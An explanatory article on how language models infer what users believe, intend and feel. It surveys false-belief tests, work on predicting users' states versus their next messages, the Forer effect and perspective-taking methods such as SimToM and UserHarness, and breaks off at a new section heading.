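# How language models infer what users believe, intend and feel

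## What it means to infer a user's mental state

Mental-state inference means using what a person says and does to work out what they believe, intend or feel. People do this routinely. A language model assistant also has to do it to suit its replies to the user, but it usually has less to go on: the user's message, the earlier conversation, and any files or tools it can open. Researchers call a belief, goal, emotion or judgement a latent state when it helps to produce a message but does not appear in it.

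A language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Given the conversation so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies so that it works as an assistant. They don't add a separate component for tracking users' beliefs. The model makes any inferences about a user while computing the next token or in text that it writes before its answer. Reasoning models make particular use of this text, since their developers have trained them to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In it, a model can, for example, compare two explanations of a complaint before replying.

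### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the general ability to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because a system of inferences about such states can be used to predict what others will do.

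Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to get at bananas that were out of reach in one of four ways, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials and made all three errors on one problem, in which the actor had to take heavy blocks out of a box. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, but they conceded that the experiment could not distinguish this from other explanations. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would have done herself. The first alternative applies readily to language models. A model trained on a huge number of conversations may continue a familiar kind of exchange correctly without working out anything about the particular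 person in it.

A better test needs a case in which the facts suggest one action and the person's belief suggests another. The reasoning, as Bloom and German (2000) explain it, is that someone who predicts correctly in such a case understands that the mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first well-known version for children in 1983 (abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*). Children aged three to nine saw a character put an object in one place and leave, and the object was then moved to a second place. The children had to say where the character would look on returning. The right answer is the first place, because the character still believes the object is there. None of the three- to four-year-olds got this right in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged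 six to nine. Forgetting does not explain much of the failure, since the children aged four to six had lost track of where the object started in only about 20% of their errors.

This is the false-belief test, in which the right answer follows from what a person wrongly believes and not from the facts. Bloom and German point out that passing also requires the child to follow two characters through a story, realise that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations. A child who fails may have had trouble with any of these.

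### Belief, intention and emotion

The three targets of inference differ in kind, and they go missing from a user's words for different reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines a belief as the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be the case. A belief need not involve any doubt or reflection. Someone at a desk believes that there is a coffee mug on it without thinking about the mug. People seldom state what they take for granted, so their beliefs tend not to appear in messages. A user who writes that a total is wrong does not add that the file on the screen is the latest version. An observer also cannot infer a belief from behaviour alone. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also think it will keep the water off and do not want to get wet. Any inference from an action to a belief therefore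 assumes something about what the person wants.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true or false, whereas a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied, depending on whether the world comes to be as the person would like. So an assistant can correct a user's mistaken belief, but it cannot in the same sense correct what the user wants. An intention adds commitment to desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes the intention to do something in the future, the further intention with which someone does what they are now doing, and doing something intentionally. The further intention matters a great deal to an assistant, but users often leave it out. A user who writes "Turn this table into a paragraph" has given the task without saying whether the paragraph is for an email or for a listener who cannot see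 the table, and the two call for different paragraphs. An intention for the future may not show in anything a user has said or done, since a person can intend to write a book review before opening the book.

Emotion is the least settled of the three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), neither philosophers nor scientists agree on a definition, though they widely accept that a typical episode has several components. For example, a hiker who meets a grizzly bear judges it dangerous, has a racing heart and an unpleasant feeling, makes a fearful expression, tends to flee, and attends to nothing else. A typed message may convey only the judgement ("this is useless") and the tendency to act ("I give up"), and the assistant has to infer the rest from these. Emotions are also usually about something. On one influential account, anger represents its object as a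 slight, so inferring that a user is angry is incomplete without inferring what they are angry at. People can also feel one thing and show another. *Theory of Mind* (Wellman, 2024), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that of five kinds of understanding tested in North American and European preschoolers, understanding this was the hardest.

### One message, three readings

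This invented example involves belief, intention and feeling. A user asks an assistant to correct a spreadsheet. The assistant corrects a new copy of the file and leaves the original unchanged. The user then writes, "It's still wrong. Never mind, I'll do it myself."

In the message, the user states a belief (something is wrong) and an intention (to do the work alone). The user doesn't say which file they have looked at, what fault they have in mind, why they are giving up or how they feel, and at least three explanations fit the message.

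| Reading | Belief | Intention | Likely emotion | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is looking at the old copy | That the file on the screen contains the assistant's correction, which is false | To redo by hand a correction that already exists | Frustration at a failure that may not have happened | Say that the correction is in a new copy, and where to find it |
| The user has found a real remaining error | That the corrected sheet still contains a mistake, which is true | To repair what the assistant missed | Frustration with good cause, and less confidence in the assistant | Admit the error, check the sheet again, and ask where the fault is if the check does not find it |
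| The user has run out of time | That another round with the assistant will take longer than finishing alone | To get a usable sheet by a deadline | Pressure, perhaps with no anger at the assistant | Give in one or two lines whatever helps the user finish, and ask for nothing |

The first reading has the structure of a false-belief test, because the corrected figures are in the new copy and the user is looking at another. An assistant that reasoned only from the facts would see that the new copy is right and conclude that the user has misjudged the figures, even though the user has correctly judged the ones on the screen.

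A reply that suits one reading of the message may not suit another. An apology for the remaining mistake suits a user who has found one, but it would confirm the false belief of the user with the old copy open, who would then repeat finished work. A user who has just spent ten minutes in the new copy and found an error will take directions to it as a refusal to listen. Asking that user which cell is wrong may be the best reply, but the same question may be the worst reply to someone with four minutes left. The readings can also overlap, since a user in a hurry is probably more likely to open the wrong file. Whether the model should act on one reading or ask depends partly on its calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

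Even a stated intention needs interpreting. A user who says "I'll do it myself" may have made a firm decision, or may be complaining and still be glad of help. In the second case, the user hasn't made the commitment that distinguishes an intention from a passing wish.

### States, traits and behaviour

Describing the user in the spreadsheet example as impatient or hard to please attributes a stable trait to them. Such a trait may make one of the three readings more likely, but it is compatible with all of them, so it doesn't settle which reply to give. A belief that the old file is the new one, by contrast, lasts only until the user opens the right copy. Feelings also need to be distinguished by how long they last. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on emotions and moods reports a common proposal that compares emotions to the weather and moods to the climate. It reserves the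 word "temperament" for longer-lasting tendencies to react in a particular way, though not all researchers draw the lines there.

Working systems do not always separate temporary mental states from lasting traits. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes a memory system for long-running dialogue, with a prompt that sorts what the system records about a user into explicit events and tentative guesses. "I feel sad" counts as explicit because the user said it, while "User is depressed" counts as a guess. One of the tests is whether ten people shown the message would all agree. This is a sensible way to separate a record from an inference, but it groups hidden goals, moods and personality traits together as guesses, although a goal may expire within minutes and a personality trait may last for years. The prompt in *Don't Box Me In* (2026) is narrower and directs a model to list the user's unstated needs,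 each with a confidence value and the evidence for it.

*Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) proposes that systems maintain explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals, intentions, emotions and knowledge, and treat behaviour as evidence for or against them. Ordinary user modelling, in Gena's account, infers preferences, traits or intents from behaviour and interaction histories, and assumes that the correlations it finds are enough to adapt the system. Gena gives the example of a robot that helps an elderly person with daily medication. At a routine check-in, the person hesitates slightly and does not mention the medicine. A profile might record low adherence. The mind-modeling robot instead holds three hypotheses, each with its own confidence: the person believes they have already taken the medicine, is uncertain or has forgotten, or is avoiding the subject. It then tentatively asks whether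 they have taken it.

In symbols, the system's hypotheses at one moment, m(t), give way to new ones by a rule

m(t+1) = U(m(t), E(t), s(t)),

where E(t) is the evidence the system has just perceived and s(t) is the system's own internal state. Gena does not fix what U is. Different systems could implement it in different ways, and the framework has had no empirical test, so it defines a task and leaves open how well anything performs it.

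The contrast may be less sharp than Gena makes it, since many older user models already contain hidden variables, as Gena acknowledges. But designers put those variables in to improve prediction, whereas a hypothesis about a belief is meant to explain why the person acted. This difference has one practical consequence, even if two systems predict a user equally well. A person can dispute "you think you have already taken it" and correct the system in a sentence, but a low adherence score gives them nothing so definite to dispute.

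Predicting a user's behaviour does not require inferring their mental state. A company that knew how often customers stop writing after "never mind" could predict that a user would stop without knowing what the user believed. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, therefore argues that a machine theory of mind should explain why people act as well as predict what they will do. Models can also identify mental states without being able to predict behaviour from them. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on human conversations, with four options per question. Most models identified a speaker's mental state at least 80% of the time. When they were given only a description of the speaker's mental states and had to choose how the conversation continued, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing.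 Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at about 83%.

### Accuracy without a verdict on understanding

Researchers have long disputed whether any of this amounts to understanding a mind. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the dispute to an ambiguity over whether a model has to give the same answers about mental states as people do, or reach them by the same computation. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table gives the right products but nobody would say that it has learned the procedure people use. On their reading, most of the positive claims about language models rest on matching answers and most of the negative ones on evidence that the computation differs, so both can be true.

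Researchers can judge from a model's answers how accurately it infers what its users believe, intend and feel, without deciding whether it understands minds as people do or uses metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Premack and Woodruff instead asked whether the chimpanzee Sarah attributed mental states at all, and put off the question of accuracy as too difficult to test. For somebody about to retype a finished spreadsheet, accuracy matters most. How the model reaches its answers still matters, because a model that succeeds by a shortcut may fail when the situation changes slightly. The negative evidence that Hu and colleagues review consists largely of such failures.

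To measure whether an inference is accurate, researchers need something to compare it with. They often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) instructs its judge to read a single turn of a conversation and mark whether the assistant has represented the user as having a psychological state. "That experience sounds frustrating" may count as attributing frustration. Because the judge must ignore the rest of the conversation, its mark shows only that the assistant made an attribution, not whether the user was frustrated. If the assistant sent that sentence to all three spreadsheet users, it could get the same mark each time, even though it would be wrong about the one who was merely short of time. *RealCompanion* (2026) argues that an attribution is worth scoring only against what someone actually wanted, and that a simulated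 user is a poor source for this because its goals are whatever its instructions specify.

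## Predicting the user's state or the user's next words

An assistant can learn by predicting something about its user and comparing the prediction with what happens. Its developers first have to choose between next-message prediction and mental-state inference. In next-message prediction, the assistant predicts the words a particular user will write next, and the user's actual message provides the right answer. Mental-state inference means working out what the user believes, intends or feels, and the right answer may never appear in the conversation.

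### The case for loose predictions

Plastic Labs, a company that builds memory systems for AI applications, argued for predicting mental states in a note of 20 February 2024, *Loose theory of mind imputations are superior to verbatim response predictions*. (To impute a state to someone is to attribute it to them.) The company has a commercial interest in the question because it sells Honcho, a service that builds a profile of each user from their messages and answers queries from applications about that user. Plastic Labs (2026) lists a price of $2 per million tokens of messages processed.

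Plastic Labs' developers first tried to predict what users would say next. They found this very hard, and not very useful because an application can't do much with a correctly guessed sentence. A language model is good at producing what people in general might plausibly say, but predicting one person's exact words on one occasion takes far more knowledge of that person than an application has. Plastic Labs guesses that even lifelong partners can do this only a few times a week.

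The company says models are much better at theory-of-mind predictions than at predicting the user's next words, and it claims four advantages for predicting the user's state. These predictions tolerate error, because a description of a user's feelings, desires, beliefs and knowledge is more likely to contain something useful than a single guess at the wording. They give the system more to learn from, since each extra claim is another chance to discover a misunderstanding. They are easier to interpret, because developers can see which claims about the user hold up. They are also more useful, because an application can pass them to later steps and adapt its behaviour to the user's state. The note contains no measurements to support these claims.

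### One state, many wordings

There is a mathematical reason why exact words are so hard to predict. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSimulator*, write the probability of a user's next response as a sum over latent states. Leaving out their separate term for the user's current situation, it is

p(message | history) = Σ p(message | state) × p(state | history),

where the sum runs over every state the user might be in. The last factor is how likely a state is, given what the user has said and done so far. The factor before it is how likely a person in that state is to send that particular message. The formula assumes that the history affects the message only through the state, so the "state" has to include anything lasting that shapes the wording, such as a habit of writing in fragments.

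Take the user with the spreadsheet, and suppose that the message in question is exactly "It's still wrong." The numbers here are invented.

| State | Probability given the history | Probability of these exact words in that state | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the old copy | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Has found a real error | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Has run out of time | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

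Adding these products gives the message a probability of 1.7%. If the model were certain that the user was looking at the old copy, the figure would rise only to 2%. A person in that state could just as well write "the total hasn't changed" or "did you save it?", and the probability is split among many such wordings. A model can therefore infer a user's state correctly and with certainty, yet almost never predict the exact message.

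The table also shows that the same wording can come from different states, since all three rows contribute to the total. If the 0.50 and the 0.30 were swapped, a real error would become the most likely explanation, but the total would still be 1.7%. Two models can therefore assign different probabilities to what the user believes and still make the same prediction about what the user will write. Seeing that message would not help determine which model is right. That would take a message or an action that is more likely in one state than in the other.

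Chen and colleagues also used records from a short-video platform to test whether reasoning about people's states improves predictions of what they do. Qwen3 models predicted almost no better when they were allowed to reason freely first. They mostly produced generic justifications and seldom tried to reconstruct the user's state. When the researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to reason in five set steps, including inferring the user's current fatigue and emotional tendency, its average score rose by 34%. Some of that gain presumably comes from training on data from the same platform rather than from the inferred states.

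### Evidence on the four advantages

How much error an assistant can tolerate in its description of a user depends on what it does with the description. Suppose a model makes five independent claims about a user, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 99%, but the chance that all five are right is 8%. This accuracy is good enough for a system that can ignore the wrong claims, but bad for one that acts on all of them.

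Language models probably make many unsupported claims about users. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. An LLM judge found that 35% to 49% of each model's claims about the person rested on a stereotype or had no basis. The rate was 27% in the most concrete task and 59% in the most imaginative. The judge marked a claim as unsupported even if it happened to match the person's hidden profile, so these are not error rates. Some tasks also required guessing, since three facts are not enough to describe an apartment, and the claims concerned lasting attributes more than passing states. Still, a system that stores such guesses as knowledge about the user will store many unsupported claims.

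Making more claims about a user does give a model more chances to be wrong. *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error* (Leer, Trost and Voruganti, 2023), from Plastic Labs, used failed predictions about users to improve later ones. This requires something to expose the error. A wrong guess about the user's next message is exposed as soon as the user writes, but a wrong guess about a belief may last for months. In a trial over eight rounds of conversation, Sun and colleagues found that nine of the twelve models added inferred attributes to their memory at a nearly constant rate, roughly five to fifteen a round. The five that accumulated fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their earlier inferences. The trial used only two invented people, and its prompt told the models to preserve what they had already recorded, so the true rate of revision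 could well be higher.

The claim about interpretability has firmer support. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 1,000 hours of everyday conversation from 14 people wearing smartwatches, and had a model derive rules about how each person behaves. One rule is that the user tends to deflect when an authority figure challenges them, but not when a peer does. Participants identified 114 such patterns that they wanted to change, and one said they valued being able to read and correct them. Participants would have had much less to correct in a list of predicted sentences.

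*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable figures on usefulness. It pairs a coding agent with a second agent that infers a developer's goals, constraints and preferences. On tasks with a simulated user and a record of earlier sessions, the pair succeeded 59.7% of the time, against 18.1% for OpenHands, an established coding agent. Professional developers who used the system for three weeks found it useful 86% of the time. Because the second agent also keeps a lasting memory of the user, the result supports modelling the user in general but doesn't isolate the value of inferring mental states.

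The other half of the company's claim, that predicted replies are of little use, now looks doubtful. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to draft an answer, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft before showing it to the user. They compared it with an assistant that followed the same procedure without training in predicting replies. The trained assistant scored 79.6% on competition mathematics, against 77.8% for the other, and passed 51.1% of coding tests, against 47.0%. These gains are close to the margin of error, but training on replies raised the score in all six comparisons. Users of the trained assistant also had to reply 8% less often in coding and 17% less often in writing.

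The predictions were far from verbatim. On a scale where 100 means that the predicted and actual replies contain the same words, they scored about 20 in mathematics, 44 in coding and 36 in writing. They could still help because a fixed set of rules classed each predicted reply simply as satisfied or unsatisfied, and an unsatisfied reply triggered a revision. The assistant predicted words, and the rules then extracted a very coarse mental state from them, so the contrast Plastic Labs draws between the two kinds of prediction is less sharp in a working system than in its note.

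Zeng and colleagues simulated all of their users with another language model, and real people may be harder to predict. Zeng and colleagues also cite work by Gong and colleagues (2026) showing that improvements on fixed theory-of-mind tests may not carry over to live interaction.

### The staff-chat test

A year after its note, the company went back to next messages. It wanted a measure of social understanding with a definite right answer, like those that developers use to train models in mathematics and coding. On 28 February 2025 Plastic Labs published the result as *Can AI Models Predict What You'll Say Next?*

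The material came from the internal Discord chat of the company's core team of five to ten people. The company extracted 123 snippets, each with six to ten messages between two people and at least two messages from each person. A model had to pick the real next message from four options, so guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the three decoys for each snippet, instructed to match the style and substance of the real message. The staff themselves found it hard to pick out the real messages consistently.

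Each model took the test with the snippet alone, with the previous 50 or 100 messages as well, or with a personality profile that a smaller model had written from those messages. Extra context helped nearly every model. The profile, about a paragraph long, generally helped at least as much as the raw messages, although GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the messages. Going from 50 messages to 100 made no significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at nearly 60% with the profile, and only it and GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 40% in any condition. Both had come out that week, and much stronger models have appeared since.

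The one snippet that the company printed suggests that knowing a user's habits helps on the test. In it, Courtland has proposed training a user's AI representative by rewarding it for behaving as the user would. The options for Vince's reply include a comparison with Tamagotchi pets, a suggestion to award points, and his real reply, which contrasts the idea with "being bayesian". All three are compatible with the same friendly interest in the proposal, so a model that had correctly inferred Vince's attitude would still have to choose between them. It helps to know that Vince likes to talk about Bayesian reasoning, the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence, and a personality profile might well mention that habit.

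The winning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also written the decoys, so it may have recognised its own writing and chosen the option that didn't look like it, which would require no knowledge of the staff. Plastic Labs acknowledges this but suggests that the high score is more impressive because the model had to reject decoys designed to be convincing. Either explanation could be right, and a rerun with decoys from several models would help to decide between them. The finding that extra context helps is more secure, since the decoys were the same in every condition and other models improved too.

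The finding about reasoning models is harder to interpret, because the company describes it in two incompatible ways. In its summary, the reasoning variant of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10 to 15 percentage points below the ordinary one. If that applies to the best score, the variant got about 45% to 50%, nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing. Later on the same page, the company says that this variant, DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini all scored "well below random performance". A model that scored well below 25% would have to pick the decoys more often than chance, which would need its own explanation. The safest reading is that the reasoning models did worse, by an uncertain amount.

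The sample is also small, at 123 snippets, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about nine points in either direction. The company's error bars show only how much the scores varied over three runs with the options in a different order, so they don't reflect this uncertainty. *TwinVoice* (2025) has since applied the four-option format to a wider range of material, asking models to pick a person's real response using that person's social-media posts, conversations or narrative texts.

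### Descriptions that fit everyone

The main objection to Plastic Labs' argument is that a loose description is easier to get right because it rules out less. "The user is unhappy about something" is at least as probable as "the user is unhappy because the total in the open file is wrong", since it is true whenever the longer statement is. A predicted message, by contrast, either matches the user's next message or doesn't. So if models describe users' states well but predict their words badly, this may show only that the descriptions ruled out very little.

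The psychologist Bertram Forer showed that people can accept an empty description of themselves as accurate. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), he gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and promised each of them a short personality sketch. A week later, he gave each student a typed sketch with their name on it. All the sketches consisted of the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Most of the statements came from a news-stand astrology book.

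Before learning this, the students rated from zero to five how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Thirty-four of the 39 gave it a four or a five, and the average was about 4.3. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true, and 38 of them accepted the one about self-criticism. They also rated the questionnaire highly, but these ratings were not significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted, and even the student who accepted only five gave the questionnaire a four.

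Most people do criticise themselves, so Forer's students were not exactly wrong to agree that they did. Their mistake was to treat a statement true of nearly everyone as evidence that the questionnaire had revealed something about them in particular. Users who confirm an assistant's description of them can make the same mistake, and so can developers who count the confirmations. This weakens the case for interpretability, because Forer's students could recognise themselves in what they read, just as participants in the smartwatch study could recognise themselves in their patterns.

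An LLM judge can score just as leniently. In one example published by Samaradivakara and colleagues, the system predicted that a participant would admit to being forgetful and suggest a workaround "without self-criticism". The participant apologised, blamed old age and suggested nothing. The judge still counted the prediction as correct, with a score of 0.73 out of 1. It could not have been scored so leniently if the system had been asked to predict the participant's exact sentence.

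### What lets an inference fail

A claim about a user's state can arguably be tested by checking the behaviour it predicts. Forer recommended something similar for clinical psychology, where he said psychologists should confirm a variety of predictions that distinguish one client from another. The personality sketch he gave his own students could not have passed this test, because every student received the same one.

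Samaradivakara and colleagues tried such a swap. Their system predicted the communicative intention of a person's next remark, such as deflecting a question, and a judge compared the prediction with a description of what the person actually said. The average score was 0.597 with the person's own patterns. It fell to 0.460 with the patterns of another participant, chosen at random, which was about the same as the 0.463 the model achieved with no information about the person. If the patterns had been vague enough to fit anyone, the swap would have made no difference. The judge's leniency casts doubt on the absolute scores, but it is less of a problem for the comparison because the same judge scored both sets of predictions.

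Another test is whether an inferred state improves predictions of what the person does later. In *ShopMind*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that two shoppers can respond differently to the same discount because one sees a bargain and the other a sign of poor quality. They trained a model on simulated shoppers to infer beliefs, uncertainties and intentions from behaviour, and found that these inferences improved predictions of which items real shoppers would click on. Nobody asked the real shoppers what they were thinking, and better predictions don't show that they held the inferred beliefs, because contradictory premises can lead to the same prediction, as Forer had already pointed out.

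To be specific enough to fail, an inference must make some observable behaviour more likely than a rival inference does. "The user is frustrated" hardly meets this test in the spreadsheet case, because all three readings allow for frustration or something close to it. "The user has the old copy open and takes it for the corrected one" meets it much better. If it is true, a user who learns where the new copy is will probably open it and stop complaining. If the user instead names a faulty cell in the new copy, the inference has failed, and it is more likely that a real error remains. The assistant can distinguish these outcomes without predicting any words of the reply.

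The model also has to infer the user's state before it sees the behaviour that the state is supposed to predict. Chen and colleagues prepared training examples for predicting what users say by showing a larger model the user's real words and having it write reasoning that led to them. This may be a good way to produce training material, but the message cannot test the inferred state, because the reasoning was written to explain that message. Testing the state would require using it to predict the user's next message.

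Developers who test a model by having it predict the user's next message can score the prediction's meaning instead of its wording. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which compares predictions made with and without access to users' thoughts, has a judge score each predicted message from 0 to 100 on whether it means the same as the real one, ignoring style and length. A prediction therefore isn't penalized for expressing the same meaning in different words. However, this scoring still doesn't distinguish between users in quite different states, who can send messages that mean the same thing.

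## Reasoning from what the user has seen to what the user believes

An assistant often knows things that its user doesn't. In the spreadsheet example, the assistant knows that it saved its correction in a new copy, but the user may have seen only the old file. A model can then answer from the true state of the world instead of from what the person knows, an error that *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) calls perspective leakage.

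Leakage is common in false-belief stories because the model reads about the event that the character missed. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who fills a cup with whole milk and doesn't see a man swap it for oat milk. Asked which latte she believes the customer received, models often answer oat milk.

Direct prompting, the simplest method, gives the model only the story and the question. Wilf and colleagues prompted GPT-4 this way on ToMi, a benchmark of short, template-built stories in which people move objects between containers. GPT-4 answered 25.5% of the false-belief questions correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that GPT-4 usually gave the object's real location.

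### Prompts that ask what the person knows

Telling a model to reason step by step before answering raised GPT-4's score to 74.25% but lowered the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 67.25% to 34%. The instruction doesn't specify whose knowledge to reason from, so a model can reason carefully from facts the character never learned.

Wilf and colleagues' method, SimToM, uses two prompts. The model first receives the story and lists the events the character knows about. It then receives only those events and the question. If the list is correct, the milk swap is missing from the second prompt and cannot affect the answer. With SimToM, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 81% on the same questions and GPT-4 scored 87.75%.

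When the researchers put both steps into a single prompt instead of two, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score dropped to 58.75%. They also paid people to do the first step by hand, and with these human-written perspectives the model scored 96%. Most of its remaining errors therefore came from misjudging what the character knew, since it could nearly always answer the question once it had the right events.

*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) examines how that first step fails. In one ToMi story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves, and Owen then moves it to a bottle. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly removed Owen's move from the story, but it also removed the sentence that put the radish in the crate. The remaining story didn't give the radish's location, and the model wrongly chose the bottle. In a sample of 50 false-belief questions, the model wrongly kept an event that the character had missed in 18% of cases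 and wrongly removed one that the character knew about in 30%.

Their alternative keeps the whole story in the prompt and has the model write out what the character knows and does not know before it answers. This cut the two error rates to 2% and 6%. On FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people leave and rejoin, GPT-4o answered 91.5% of false-belief questions correctly with this prompt and 79.6% with SimToM. A version that wrote the same explanation and then removed the events the character did not know about did worse, so removing events seems to cause some of the errors.

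This result is convenient for anyone building an assistant. A model can answer a quiz about Liam even if it loses track of the bottle, but an assistant helping the spreadsheet user has to track both the new copy and the user's ignorance of it, so that it can tell the user where the copy is.

A ledger prompt asks the model for a fuller written record. In Qian and colleagues' version, the model tracks the environment and each person's observations, beliefs, goals, actions and messages, then rejects any answer that contradicts the record. They tested it on five benchmarks and averaged the scores. GPT-5.4 scored 72.61% with direct prompting and 77.72% with the ledger. It scored about the same, 78.04%, when told to assume each answer in turn was true and look for a contradiction. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 78.42% with direct prompting and 79.65% with the ledger.

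The ledger raised GPT-5.4's score by 11 points on one benchmark but lowered it by 11 on another. The two smallest models lost more than 13 points on average, though some of that loss may come from answers in the wrong format, which counted as failures. Such a ledger is also only text the model has written, and nothing checks that each entry follows from the one before.

### The UserHarness loop

UserHarness, which Qian and colleagues published in May 2026, moves the ledger out of the model's text and into a program. For a single user, the program repeats four steps:

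O(t) = Ω(E(t))

B(t) = Γ(B(t−1), O(t))

A(t) = π(G, B(t))

E(t+1) = T(E(t), A(t))

E is the environment, meaning everything that is true at that moment, and Ω selects the observation O, the part of E that the user can see or hear. Γ updates the user's earlier belief B using O. π gives the action A that follows from the user's belief and goal G, and T gives the resulting environment. The environment affects the user's belief only through O, so a fact that the user has not observed cannot affect the belief or the action.

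The program updates the user's belief about something only when the user observes it change. A message affects only the beliefs of people who hear or receive it. Two people who watch an event together can each believe that the other saw it, and the program needs this to answer questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Events unrelated to the question don't change any relevant belief.

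To apply the loop to the spreadsheet example, suppose the user keeps the original file open throughout, and the assistant says the total is fixed but doesn't mention a new copy.

| Environment | What the user observes | What the user believes | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original file has a wrong total | The wrong total | The total needs correcting | Asks the assistant to correct it |
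| A new copy has the right total, and the original is unchanged | The assistant's reply | The open file now has the right total | Checks the open file |
| The same two files | The wrong total, still on the screen | The correction failed | Writes "It's still wrong. Never mind, I'll do it myself." |

UserHarness then checks each possible answer against this record. It rejects any answer that requires the user to know something they have not observed, hold a belief that nothing supports, or act against their own belief and goal. For example, it rejects "The user has found a mistake in the new copy" because this user has never opened the new copy, while "The user thinks the correction failed" passes the check.

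The language model still translates the story into facts that the program can use, checks the program's conclusion, and answers the question itself, under the same rules, if the program reaches no conclusion. Qian and colleagues limit the model's ability to overrule the program. When they let models replace any of the program's conclusions, average accuracy fell for every model tested, because many of the conclusions the models replaced were correct.

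Separate evidence supports treating belief and action as different steps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, identified people's mental states 99.4% of the time on one benchmark but predicted what they would do next only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so the model was again well below chance, perhaps because it predicted what someone who knew the facts would do. Adding a reminder of the person's mental state to the prompt raised its accuracy at predicting actions to 63.2%. So the model's knowledge of the facts may leak in again when it predicts an action, even if it has just identified the person's belief correctly.

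### How much of the gain comes from fitted code

UserHarness averaged 95.94% with Claude Opus, its best result, and 95.64% with GPT-5.4. The strongest earlier system in the comparison was AutoToM, which infers people's mental states from their behaviour. It scored 82.43%, 13.5 points below UserHarness's best result, but it ran on the much older GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues respond that with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, UserHarness scored 93.94%, still higher than AutoToM.

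A small model can score that high partly because the program does most of the reasoning. The paper's appendix describes a separate set of rules for each benchmark. For example, the rules for ToMi track who enters and leaves a room and who moves what. Qian and colleagues also ran these rules without a language model, after refining them on the wording of the test questions but not on the answers. The table compares this version with GPT-5.4 on each benchmark.

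| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, direct prompt | GPT-5.4, ledger prompt | Rules with no model | UserHarness with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (moved objects) | 79.72% | 85.72% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| BigToM (everyday stories) | 86.92% | 98.25% | 6.75% | 97.67% |
| MMToM-QA (searches around a home) | 48.67% | 62.83% | 91.33% | 97.83% |
| MuMA-ToM (helping and hindering) | 75.67% | 64.78% | 93.67% | 95.89% |
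| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 72.08% | 77.00% | 86.42% | 86.83% |
| Average | 72.61% | 77.72% | 75.63% | 95.64% |

On four of the benchmarks, the rules alone come within seven points of the full UserHarness system, and on two of those they match it or nearly do. On BigToM, whose stories use more natural language, the rules fail almost completely, so the system has to rely on the language model. But GPT-5.4 does slightly better on BigToM with the ledger prompt than with UserHarness, and the same is true of all eight models the researchers tested both ways. Using the rules alone on the other four benchmarks and the ledger prompt on BigToM would give an average of about 94%, less than two points below UserHarness with GPT-5.4.

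Qian and colleagues defend the rules as a way of reading each benchmark's format, since they contain no answers, and acknowledge that some of these benchmarks may be vulnerable to this kind of programming. Both points are fair, but users don't write in a benchmark's format, so a developer can't expect the same gain on real messages. The order of reasoning, from observation to belief to action, is the part most likely to carry over, and the ledger prompt already has it. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) recommends building belief tests that stay hard even after a model has received a full record of how the situation changed. Such tests would better measure what a language model adds.

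### Whether longer reasoning helps

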